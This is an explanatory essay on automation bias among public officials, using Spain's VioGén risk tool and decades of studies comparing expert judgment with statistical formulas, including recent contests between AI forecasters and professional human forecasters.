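# Over-trust in algorithmic recommendations: automation bias among public officials and the debate over clinical and statistical prediction

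## What it means to trust a formula too much

Public officials in many countries now see a computed score or a proposed decision before they decide individual cases, and researchers disagree about how far they should follow it. Spanish police work this way when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer interviews her and enters her answers in VioGén, a system that rates the risk that the same man will attack her again. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that in January 2025 a woman called Lina went to the police in Benalmádena because her former partner was threatening her. VioGén's 35 questions covered the intensity of the abuse, the man's access to weapons and his mental health, among other things, and the result was "medium", the middle of five levels from "negligible" to "extreme". A "medium" rating required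 an officer to follow up within 30 days, while a "high" rating would have required it within a week. Lina died three weeks later in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner.

VioGén applies a fairly simple formula on a large scale. *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (El País, 2026) reports more than eight million assessments since 2007 and over 100,000 active cases. According to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, the version in force until 2024 used classical statistics, with no artificial intelligence, to combine a closed list of risk factors into a risk level. The exact formula is secret, but the psychologist in charge told AlgorithmWatch, for its *Automating Society Report 2020*, that it gives more weight to the items that studies link most closely to reoffending. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and a 2014 study found that they accepted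 the computed level 95% of the time.

The 95% figure could mean that police have handed the decision to a program, as critics believe. It is also the figure we would hope to see if the program were right 95% of the time and officers could tell when it was wrong.

### Two ways to combine the facts

VioGén uses mechanical prediction, often called statistical or actuarial prediction, which combines the facts of a case by a fixed, reproducible rule such as an equation, a table or a computer program. In clinical prediction, a person instead thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and comes to a view. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, apply the term "clinical" to parole boards and admissions committees as well as psychiatrists.

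An algorithmic recommendation is a score, category or proposed decision that a mechanical procedure gives to a person who has the final say. It need not rest on statistics. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on eligibility for benefits. Caseworkers may see it as a program that simply "implements the law" and therefore can't be biased in the way a data-driven system can. The public register that lists Avola stresses that the caseworker decides, which the paper calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". This concern is about what could happen, so it isn't evidence of what Avola's users do.

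Grove and Meehl distinguish the kind of data from the way someone combines them. A psychologist who looks over a profile of test scores and forms an impression is predicting clinically, even though the scores are numbers. An impression can also go into an equation as one item among others. One of their examples is a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined its 30 items mechanically, although some were highly interpretive ratings by psychiatrists, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character.

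VioGén mixes the two in the same way. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that one of VioGén's questions is whether the aggressor has shown controlling behaviour, which somebody has to judge from an interview. The officer therefore uses judgment twice, first to answer the questions and then to accept or change the risk level. This weakens the common objection that a computer can't see what an experienced officer sees, because the formula can use whatever the officer can enter in the form. The objection still holds for private information, meaning facts available to the official but not to the algorithm.

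### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or its lack of output, without properly considering contrary or missing information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on people monitoring simulated flights, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contradictory information. For example, a caseworker makes an omission error by never opening a fraudulent file because no alert appeared, and a commission error by stopping a family's benefit on a false alert even though payslips in the folder contradict it.

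The problem persists with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

Researchers measure different things under the name "automation bias." Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, describe it as undue deference in the face of warning signals, but they test only whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives equivalent advice against the same contrary evidence. An official who deferred far too much to both equally would show no automation bias on that test.

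The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgment. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) treats this as under-reliance and gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. An official can commit both faults, depending on who the case is about. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily because it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person. A caseworker who accepts high-risk scores for immigrants but questions them for everyone else may still have an ordinary acceptance rate (the share of recommendations followed).

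Some officials follow a recommendation without trusting it much. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's proposal because they lack the time or skill to do anything else, or because they want to reduce their own responsibility. From the outside this looks the same as automation bias, but telling such people that the computer makes mistakes would probably not help.

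### Four possible cases

An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. The recommendation can be right or wrong, and the official can follow or override it, which makes four cases. The names below follow *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

| | Official follows the advice | Official overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental override (under-trust) |
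| **Advice is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (over-trust) | Corrective override |

The deference column of the table includes both a success, accepting good advice, and a mistake, accepting bad advice. An acceptance rate of 95% therefore shows only how often people accepted the advice. It may not even show that the advice influenced them, because someone who agrees with a machine may have reached the same conclusion alone. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts reliance only where a person has first committed to an answer and then sees advice that contradicts it. That sort of information is scarce for VioGén. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that there are no good answers about how officers use the tool.

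The cases that reach the newspapers come mostly from the over-trust cell, because a correct rating followed by effective protection isn't news. In Madrid in 2022, the algorithm rated Lobna Hemid's risk "low". Police accepted the rating, and her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later. Under-trust occasionally reaches a court. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman whose risk the algorithm rated "low" and whom the officers, without further inquiry, recorded as having no appreciable risk. In 2020 a Spanish court held the interior ministry liable for the deficient protection she received. (This seems to conflict with the rule against lowering a level; either the rule came later or the officers got round it.) With five levels of risk, a rating can be more or less wrong. Here the algorithm's was probably too low already, and the officers' override made it worse.

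Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. The last part of that definition is contested. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes a demanding view, arguing that people who accept everything a highly accurate system recommends are merely complying, even if they get good results, because they have not distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

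Fok and Weld think it is a mistake to grade people by outcomes in this way (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They imagine two loan applicants with identical files and identical forecasts, one of whom defaults while the other repays. Grading by outcome makes it right to follow the forecast for one applicant and wrong for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead grade the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate if one could expect the machine to do better than the person, given what was known at the time. An unsure person who is right 60% of the time should defer to a machine that is right 99.999% of the time, and doing so is not an error of judgment even on the rare occasion when the machine is wrong.

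This seems the fairer standard for officials, but it is harder to apply because someone has to estimate how accurate the official and the formula each are on cases of that kind. Lina's death alone cannot show whether an officer was wrong to accept "medium". That depends on what the officer knew, or could easily have found out, that the formula left out.

### Counting right and wrong predictions

Suppose 100 women report violence and 10 of them will be attacked again by their partners. A formula flags 20 women as high risk, including 7 of those 10. The other 13 flagged women are false positives, because they are not attacked again. The 3 women who are attacked again but were not flagged are false negatives. The formula is right about the 7 and about the remaining 77, so its hit rate, the share of all predictions that are correct, is 84%.

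A formula that flagged nobody would have a hit rate of 90% but would protect no one. The hit rate is therefore a poor guide when the feared event is rare, unless one also asks which kinds of errors the formula makes. A false positive here wastes police time, but one in a bail court may deprive a defendant of liberty.

Two officers might each use the first formula, which gets 84 of 100 predictions right, and override it ten times. The first officer corrects two errors but reverses eight correct predictions, which leaves 78 right. The second corrects six errors and reverses four correct predictions, which leaves 86 right. Both accept 90% of the formula's predictions, but the first does worse than the formula alone and the second does better. In a yes-or-no prediction, overrides raise the hit rate only if more than half of them fall on the formula's errors. Because only 16 of these 100 predictions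 are errors, an officer who overrode at random would, on average, lower the hit rate.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates how often a person follows advice from how well they choose when to follow it. Let *R* be the expected score of an ideally rational decision-maker, and *B* the expected score of the real person. *Rᵐ* lies between them and is the best score available to someone who follows the advice as often as the real person does but weighs each case perfectly. *R − Rᵐ* is the loss from following the advice too often or too rarely, and *Rᵐ − B* is the loss from misjudging when to follow it. The two officers have the same first loss but differ in the second.

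People can start following advice more or less often without getting better at choosing when to follow it. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that used photographs and technical specifications. People followed the advice more when the display showed that the two sources agreed. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more.

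### Two literatures, opposite advice

Grove and Meehl want experts to defer more to formulas. They report that across 136 studies, mechanical prediction almost invariably equalled or beat clinical prediction, yet most professionals kept relying on their own judgment. They also reject the compromise of using both methods, because in most settings the two disagree in a sizable share of cases. If an equation predicts that a dental school applicant will do well and the dean's committee predicts that the applicant will do poorly, the school has to choose which prediction to follow.

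Recent evidence suggests that police judgment can be bad enough to make this advice attractive. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) examines officers in England and Wales, who must predict serious repeat abuse with little support beyond a flawed questionnaire. Their predictions were poor, and in some cases worse than chance.

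Researchers who study automation bias worry that officials defer too much to algorithmic recommendations. Governments often justify these systems by saying that a human makes the final decision, but that safeguard does little to prevent mistakes if the human doesn't catch the system's errors.

Both groups can be right about what they studied, because a formula may be more accurate than officials on average while officials still approve errors that checking the file would have revealed. Grove and Meehl compared experts with formulas, whereas Skitka planted wrong advice beside instruments that participants knew were always accurate. This gave participants a reliable way to catch the wrong advice, which a bail judge lacks. Even in that experiment, people with the aid got more right overall than people without it.

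In practice, the two camps divide over cases where the official and the formula disagree. They dispute whether officials who override a formula are right more often than the formula would have been, and whether officials can tell which cases to override. The answers may well vary from person to person. Grogger and colleagues found that the more skilled officers used information from outside the questionnaire to improve their predictions, while the less skilled became less accurate when they used it.

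### What each kind of study can show

Accuracy comparisons, such as those Grove and Meehl collected, are the best evidence on whether experts or formulas predict better overall, but they provide little evidence about what experts would do if they saw the formula's answer. In laboratory studies, the researcher knows the correct answer and decides when the advice will be wrong, and so can place every decision in the correct cell of the table. But these studies are less realistic; the participants in Skitka's first study, for example, were 80 undergraduates earning course credit. Experiments with officials, such as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, use more relevant participants, though decisions in a survey have no consequences for anyone.

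Court data concern real defendants, but they have a large gap because outcomes are visible only for some decisions. If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended on release. This is called the selective labels problem. Police data have a similar defect. An officer who rates a woman as high risk and then protects her may prevent the attack, which makes a sound warning look like a false positive. Grogger and colleagues had to adjust for this before they could evaluate the officers.

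Administrative records cover far more decisions than any experiment and can show how often officials override the score, but they rarely show what an official would have decided without it. Official inquiries can cover matters that no dataset records, such as what managers told staff to do and who ignored the complaints. But governments usually open an inquiry after a system has failed, so inquiries are a poor guide to how often systems fail.

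## Studies that compare expert judgment with a formula

The earliest study known to Grove and Meehl that compared experts with a formula came out of a parole scandal in Illinois. In 1926 prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) reports that the governor then appointed a commission of experts, including the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who looked for facts that separated the men who succeeded on parole from those who failed.

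Burgess compared the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, on 21 factors such as type of offence, age and work record. According to *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955), a man got one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group with a lower violation rate than parolees as a whole. Burgess then added up the points, giving every factor the same weight. Among men with 16 points or more, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer.

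Grove and Meehl write instead that expert opinion settled which factors were favourable. If Schuessler is right, Burgess tested his score on the same cases he had built it from, which makes any formula look more accurate than it is. The effect was probably small, though, because he had so many cases and fitted no weights. Grove and Meehl also call the factors "objective", which is an overstatement. Stevenson and Cox report that one factor was the man's "social type", with categories such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well, and another was his race or nationality.

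Prison psychiatrists had also predicted how parolees would do. Grove and Meehl mention three psychiatrists, but Meehl's 1954 book gives figures for two, which Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces:

| | Burgess's count | One psychiatrist | The other psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of success that proved right | 76% | 85% | 80% |
| Predictions of failure that proved right | 69% | 30% | 51% |

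The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They could also call a case "doubtful" and make no prediction, while the count classified everyone.

Their small advantage may only mean that they predicted failure more freely. Someone who does that will be wrong about failure more often, but the men left in the "success" pile will be safer bets. Burgess's table, which Schuessler reprints, makes it possible to check. It covers 1,000 men, 285 of whom violated parole, and the count's figures fit a rule that predicts failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer. Suppose we move the line and predict failure for everyone with nine points or fewer. The count is then right about 51% of its predicted failures and 86% of its predicted successes, which equals or beats both psychiatrists on both rows. (This assumes that the psychiatrists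 judged a similar mix of men.)

Even so, the formula was only slightly more accurate than predicting success for all 1,000 men. That prediction would have been right 71.5% of the time, while Burgess's count was right about 76% of the time, using the cutoff he seems to have chosen. Schuessler reports a later check of 22 published tables of this kind, which found that they reduced errors by an average of only 16% compared with making the same prediction for everybody.

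### Counsellors, psychiatrists and Meehl's book

In 1939 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin gave experts much more information than the formula used. He followed 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades by putting each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation built on data from earlier students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades. They had the clerk's two numbers, further test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview.

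For the women, the counsellors' predictions correlated .69 with actual grades and the equation's correlated .70, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the men, the correlations were .35 and .45. Meehl's book treats the result as a tie because the differences were not statistically significant, whereas Grove and Meehl, writing 42 years later, report a significant advantage for the equation among men. Because the study included only 73 men, the book's interpretation looks safer. Under either interpretation, the counsellors' extra information did not make their predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

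Wittman's 1941 electroshock scale, which had 30 items including psychiatrists' own impressions, produced a much larger gap. The figures below show how often each method correctly predicted each outcome. Grove and Meehl took them from a graph in the original.

| Outcome after treatment | Psychiatrists right | Scale right | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
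| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

Over all 343 patients, that comes to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists probably had an unfair advantage, because patients' outcomes were judged at a staff meeting, and people who remember their own forecasts may see what they expected.

Meehl collected such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He counted between 16 and 20, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated. Meehl was more cautious than the book's reputation suggests, and thought it too early for a strong generalisation. He pointed out that nearly all the studies concerned one of three outcomes (success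 in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis), that nobody knew how skilled many of the clinicians were, and that some researchers had tested equations on the same cases used to build them.

One study in the book, by Melton, resembles the situation of an official who sees a score on a screen. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly so. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they tended to do worse than the equation alone, which suggests that departing from it reduced their accuracy, although the result was of borderline significance. However, poor predictors who could use the table caught up with the good ones.

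### The 136 studies

By 1996 there was enough research for a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others. Grove and Meehl looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical prediction. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcies.

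Their rules for excluding studies matter more than the total. They dropped comparisons in which the two methods had predicted for different people, since one might have had the easier cases. They also dropped some in which clinicians could pass on hard cases but the formula could not, and Burgess's study would seem to fail this test. Both methods had to have the same information, or one had to have everything the other had and more. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information, and in none did the formula have more. That advantage could help explain a win for the clinicians, but not a win for the formula.

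Grove and Meehl converted results to a common scale so they could compare studies that measured accuracy differently. They used an arcsine transformation for hit rates and Fisher's *z* for correlations. Within each study, they took the median difference between formula and clinician, and counted one as more accurate if it led by at least 0.1. Around the middle of the scale, 0.1 is the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of .50 and .57. Near the top, it corresponds to a smaller gap, such as 90% to about 95% correct.

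Of the 136 studies Grove and Meehl reviewed, the formula was more accurate in 64, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians excel, but the eight studies had nothing obvious in common. They attributed those results to chance and to the clinicians having extra information. Experience and professional training made almost no difference to how well clinicians did compared with the formula, which counts against the idea that long experience entitles an official to overrule it.

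Formulas clearly beat experts in 47% of the studies and tied with them in another 47%, so the result is often summarised as "formulas equal or beat experts 94% of the time". Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit ties to the formula because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they also give an example in which the clinician was usually cheaper: a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour usually needed 10 to 40 minutes to interpret the test. In a system like VioGén, an officer has to interview the woman anyway, so the formula saves only the work of judging the case afterwards. For public decisions, it seems better to count ties separately than to credit them to the formula.

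When an expert and a formula are equally accurate on a yes-or-no question, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree, because exactly one of them must be right in each. An official who always overruled the formula in those cases would therefore gain no accuracy. If the formula is right 60% of the time and the expert 50%, and they disagree in 30 cases out of 100, the formula is right in 20 of those 30 and the expert in 10. But these are averages for experts who judged alone. An official who sees the formula's score and overrules it only occasionally might pick the 10 cases where the formula is wrong.

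### Later counts

Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The 1996 count of 64 to 8 matches the end of each range most favorable to formulas. Even in the least favorable analysis, formulas did substantially better about twice as often as clinicians.

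Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research and describe statistical methods as having "somewhat greater accuracy" overall. The advantage was 13% in the most rigorous studies, and it varied with the type of prediction, the setting and the amount of information available. They advise counselling psychologists on when to use a formula and when they can rely on clinical methods.

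*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is the comparison closest to the work of an ordinary personnel office. It pools 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas predicted how applicants would do at work or in education. The table gives the average correlations between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
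|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations in question and often had more information than the formula. The formula's advantage is large for job performance, but even a correlation of .44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between employees. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for equations that fit one sample too closely, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform the formula. Experts did better in some individual studies, such as a 1964 study of 38 students in which faculty ratings had a correlation of .74, compared with .54 for the formula.

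### How far to trust old studies

The studies with known dates in Kuncel and colleagues' meta-analysis run from 1943 to 2003, and one of its 25 samples had experts' predictions for just 23 people. The meta-analyses draw partly on the same old studies (the students Sarbin studied are also in Kuncel's), so they do not independently confirm one another. Few of the experts were officials whose decisions were governed by statute, open to appeal and likely to be reported in the press.

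The age of these studies is, by itself, a weak reason to discount them. The formulas of the 1940s were crude, and there is no obvious reason why human judgment should have improved since then while formulas did not. If the old studies are misleading about the present, they probably understate how well formulas can perform.

A more serious problem is how the studies measure accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) looked at rules that help doctors diagnose illness. It attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to different thresholds, meaning how much suspicion each requires before calling a case positive. Whether the rule or the doctor is preferable for a given illness then depends on the harm of a missed diagnosis and of a false alarm. Burgess's psychiatrists are a small example of this. An official with a worse hit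 rate than a formula may be a worse predictor or may only be more afraid of one kind of error, and a meta-analysis of hit rates cannot separate the two. Correlations such as Kuncel's are less affected, because they measure how well people are put in the right order and don't depend on a single threshold.

### Judgment inside the formula

The psychologist Robert Holt, the best known of Meehl's early critics, argued from the 1950s onwards that the comparisons were unfair to clinicians. In his view, most studies compared a carefully developed formula with "naive" clinicians, who had to predict something unfamiliar from whatever data were available. He thought the formula should instead be compared with a "sophisticated" clinician, who had studied what success in the task required, chosen suitable measures and checked them on earlier cases, and only then used judgment to combine the information.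 Holt also stressed that a formula itself depends on human judgment, because somebody has to decide what to measure before anything can be calculated.

In *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004), Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger objected that "clinical" had come to cover both what clinicians observe and how they combine those observations. A clinician who has spent hours with a patient may describe that patient very well, and a description recorded on a standard rating scale can serve as input to an equation.

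Grove and Meehl had already accepted much of this, as their use of Wittman's scale shows. Meehl's book has an even clearer example, in which skilled readers of social casework files rated several fairly complex features of each case. A crude index of those ratings correlated .52 with later progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases. The readers could recognize relevant features but could not combine them into a useful prediction. When they predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions were worthless and they did not agree with one another.

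Westen and Weinberger's argument is a good defence of experts as observers, but not a reason to let them overrule the formula's total. Holt's complaint about unprepared clinicians is stronger against the early studies, and Meehl conceded part of it in his own caveats. It is weaker against Kuncel's, where the experts knew the jobs and had plenty of information. Perhaps hardly anyone has tested Holt's ideal clinician, but most public offices don't employ one.

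### From the average to a particular office

Grove and Meehl reject two objections that a head of service might still raise after accepting this evidence, that her own staff are better than average and that her clients are different. On the first, they ask what except pride would lead someone without a record of results to claim to be one of the clinicians who beat the formula, if only one or two in a hundred have done so. On the second, they argue that if a formula has been 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places, it could lose half of that advantage in a new clinic and still be more accurate. The formula's weights need not be exactly right for the new population, because even rough weights tend to work well.

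A table built on past cases may not predict later ones accurately, though it is reasonable to start by assuming that it will. Illinois prisons adopted Burgess's method in the 1930s, and researchers built a new table in 1938 from 9,000 cases. Schuessler describes a check on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, whose violation rates were about 13% lower than the table predicted because conditions had changed since it was built. Such an error is fairly harmless if the table still ranks people correctly, since an office can adjust the overall level each year, and the criminologist Lloyd Ohlin worked out a way to do so. A more serious error appeared in a study of federal prisoners, where the ranking itself became unreliable. A table built on men released in the year to June 1934 ranked them neatly by risk, but among men released in the following six months the pattern was erratic and may have been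 due to chance.

An office can find out which of these situations it is in by checking predictions against its own cases, but not from averages across 136 studies. Grove and Meehl suggest recording the formula's prediction and the staff's prediction for a few hundred cases and having a clerk count how often each was right. They rightly observe that people who demand local proof for a formula rarely demand it for their own judgment. However, a simple count will be misleading where detention or police protection changes the outcome. Until an office has a usable record, the research supports presuming that the formula is at least as accurate as the staff, provided that someone has recently checked the formula on similar people.

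### AI systems against professional forecasters

The newest contests match people against language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read and answer in ordinary prose. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best AI bots on questions about future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 17.7 points in the first quarter of 2025, 20.03 in the second, and 1.25 in spring 2026.

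Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the result depends heavily on which AI is used. The professionals are also an unusually strong comparison group. They forecast constantly, learn how each question turned out and have a published score, none of which is true of a typical parole board.

Another contest, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) gives its conclusion in the title. A critique called *The copier line* points out that on its market questions the forecasters could see the current market price, and that 442 of 527 did worse than that price. None demonstrably beat it. An entrant who simply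 copied the price would have outscored most of the field, so parity on those questions may partly show that AI systems and people are similarly good at not spoiling a number that is already in front of them. (That is a useful skill for an official with a risk score, as it happens.)

*AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (The Scientist, 2026) reports interim scores from a comparison of predictions for football's World Cup. Measured against the betting odds, language models led with −158, followed by the public with −725 and traditional betting models with −2,322. If this ranking held, it would reverse Meehl's result by putting the conventional formula last, but a mid-tournament count is weak evidence and most of the people were fans.

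All these questions concern public events, and a model can read as much about those as anyone. The contests show that language models can now match very good human forecasters on such questions. But much of what matters to a caseworker may never have been written down, so the contests don't show how a model would do against a social worker who has visited the home.

### Is a language model a formula?

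It is unclear whether AI forecasters count as clinical or statistical prediction in Meehl's sense. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes an AI forecaster as a leading language model with a scaffold of prompts and tools. It reads news and background material, reasons in words and gives a probability, which seems similar to how a clinician works.

Grove and Meehl, however, count a computer program as mechanical if its predictions are "precisely reproducible", regardless of what the process resembles. Some of the 136 studies used the artificial intelligence of their day. Whether a language model that reads a narrative file meets this condition depends on how an office runs it. A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, so if the random element in its choice of words is switched off, the model should, in principle, give the same file the same rating every time.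 But many services leave the random element on, suppliers replace their models, and a model that searches the web may find different pages the next day. Two caseworkers who word their requests differently are also, in effect, using different procedures.

An office that fixed a language model, its instructions and its settings would technically meet the definition of a mechanical procedure, but it could not treat the results of the 136 studies as evidence of its own accuracy. Most of the formulas in those studies took a short list of facts and treated each fact by the same rule in every case. A language model may give the same fact more weight in one file than in another, depending on how the rest of the page is worded. That could be insight, or it could be the inconsistency for which Meehl's followers criticise clinicians. Only a comparison on real files with known outcomes could show which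 it is, and mechanical methods differed in accuracy even in Grove and Meehl's collection.

An office could also use such a model more modestly, by having it read the narrative and answer set questions, such as whether the file mentions a weapon, and then putting the answers into an ordinary equation. This is Wittman's arrangement, with the model replacing the psychiatrists. The equation would combine the answers the same way every time, and a caseworker who doubted the result could check each answer against the file.

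## Why formulas do well

Unlike people, an equation gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. A psychologist may rate a patient differently on Friday than on Monday after a bad night or a run of unusually disturbed patients. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured how much accuracy experts lose through this inconsistency by comparing their predictions with those of equations built from their own judgments.

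### Judges against models of themselves

Goldberg used personality-test profiles that Paul Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists each rated how psychotic every patient seemed, based on the 11 scores in the patient's profile. For each psychologist, Goldberg then used regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the diagnoses at this stage, so each equation's only information about psychosis came from the psychologist's ratings.

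Goldberg then checked both against the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had .31. The gain was small, but any gain is surprising when the models only imitated the psychologists, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. (Grove and Meehl write that every model was, but that is true only for the 200 patients from one of the seven settings.) When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

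His explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction push ratings up or down for reasons unrelated to the patient, and the equation leaves these errors out. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings supports this. It had a correlation of .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had presumably already cancelled most of the random errors, leaving the model little to remove. The panel of 29 did better than the typical model of a single psychologist, but few offices can have 29 people read every file.

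### The lens model

How much a judge loses through inconsistency depends on the task and on what else the judge knows. Goldberg worked this out with the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which the same recorded facts partly predict both the outcome and the judge's opinion of it. The equation is:

*r* = *G*·*Rₑ*·*Rₛ* + *C*·√(1 − *Rₑ*²)·√(1 − *Rₛ*²)

- *r* is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
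- *Rₑ* measures how predictable the outcome is. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the recorded facts.
- *Rₛ* measures how predictable the judge is. It is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and shows how well the judge's apparent weights match the best ones.
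- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, in the outcomes and in the judge's predictions. It is positive if the judge responds to something real that the sums miss, such as private information or a telling pattern among the recorded facts.

A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so *Rₛ* is 1, the second term of the equation is zero, and the model's accuracy is *G*·*Rₑ*.

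Suppose *Rₑ* is .6, *G* is .8 and *Rₛ* is .7. If the judge knows nothing beyond the recorded facts and sees no special patterns in them, *C* is 0. The judge's accuracy is then .8 × .6 × .7, or about .34, while the model's is .8 × .6, or .48. The two square roots are .8 and about .71, so each extra .1 of *C* adds nearly .06 to the judge's accuracy. The judge becomes more accurate than the model when *C* exceeds about .25. The judge's accuracy is about .45 when *C* is .2 and about .51 when *C* is .3.

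A judge with enough valid private information can therefore beat a model of her own habits. Beating a formula fitted to the outcomes is harder. In this example that formula has an accuracy of .6, and the judge would need a *C* of about .46 to beat it. But even with a *C* of .3, her rating would be valuable to an office that added it to the formula as one more item, because the best combination of the two would have an accuracy of about .65.

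A low *Rₛ* can reflect carelessness, but it can also arise when a judge responds consistently to a fact missing from the file. Such a judge is hard to imitate with a weighted sum of what the file contains. Asking the judge to rate some cases twice would help to tell these explanations apart.

### How much inconsistency costs experts

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these quantities for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. On average, the judges had an accuracy of .55 and the models of them .64. *C* averaged only .05, partly because many laboratory experiments used artificial tasks in which there was nothing else to know. Where the judges were experts, *C* averaged .17.

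With the experts' average values, the equation gives an accuracy of about .48 for the expert and .50 for the model. This calculation is rough, but a later meta-analysis, Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), found a similar result for experts. Across 52 tasks that resembled real decisions, models beat judges by .07 on average. The gain was .12 over novices and .03 over experts, with an uncertainty range of −.07 to .10 for experts. An office that replaced its experienced staff with models of them might therefore gain no accuracy.

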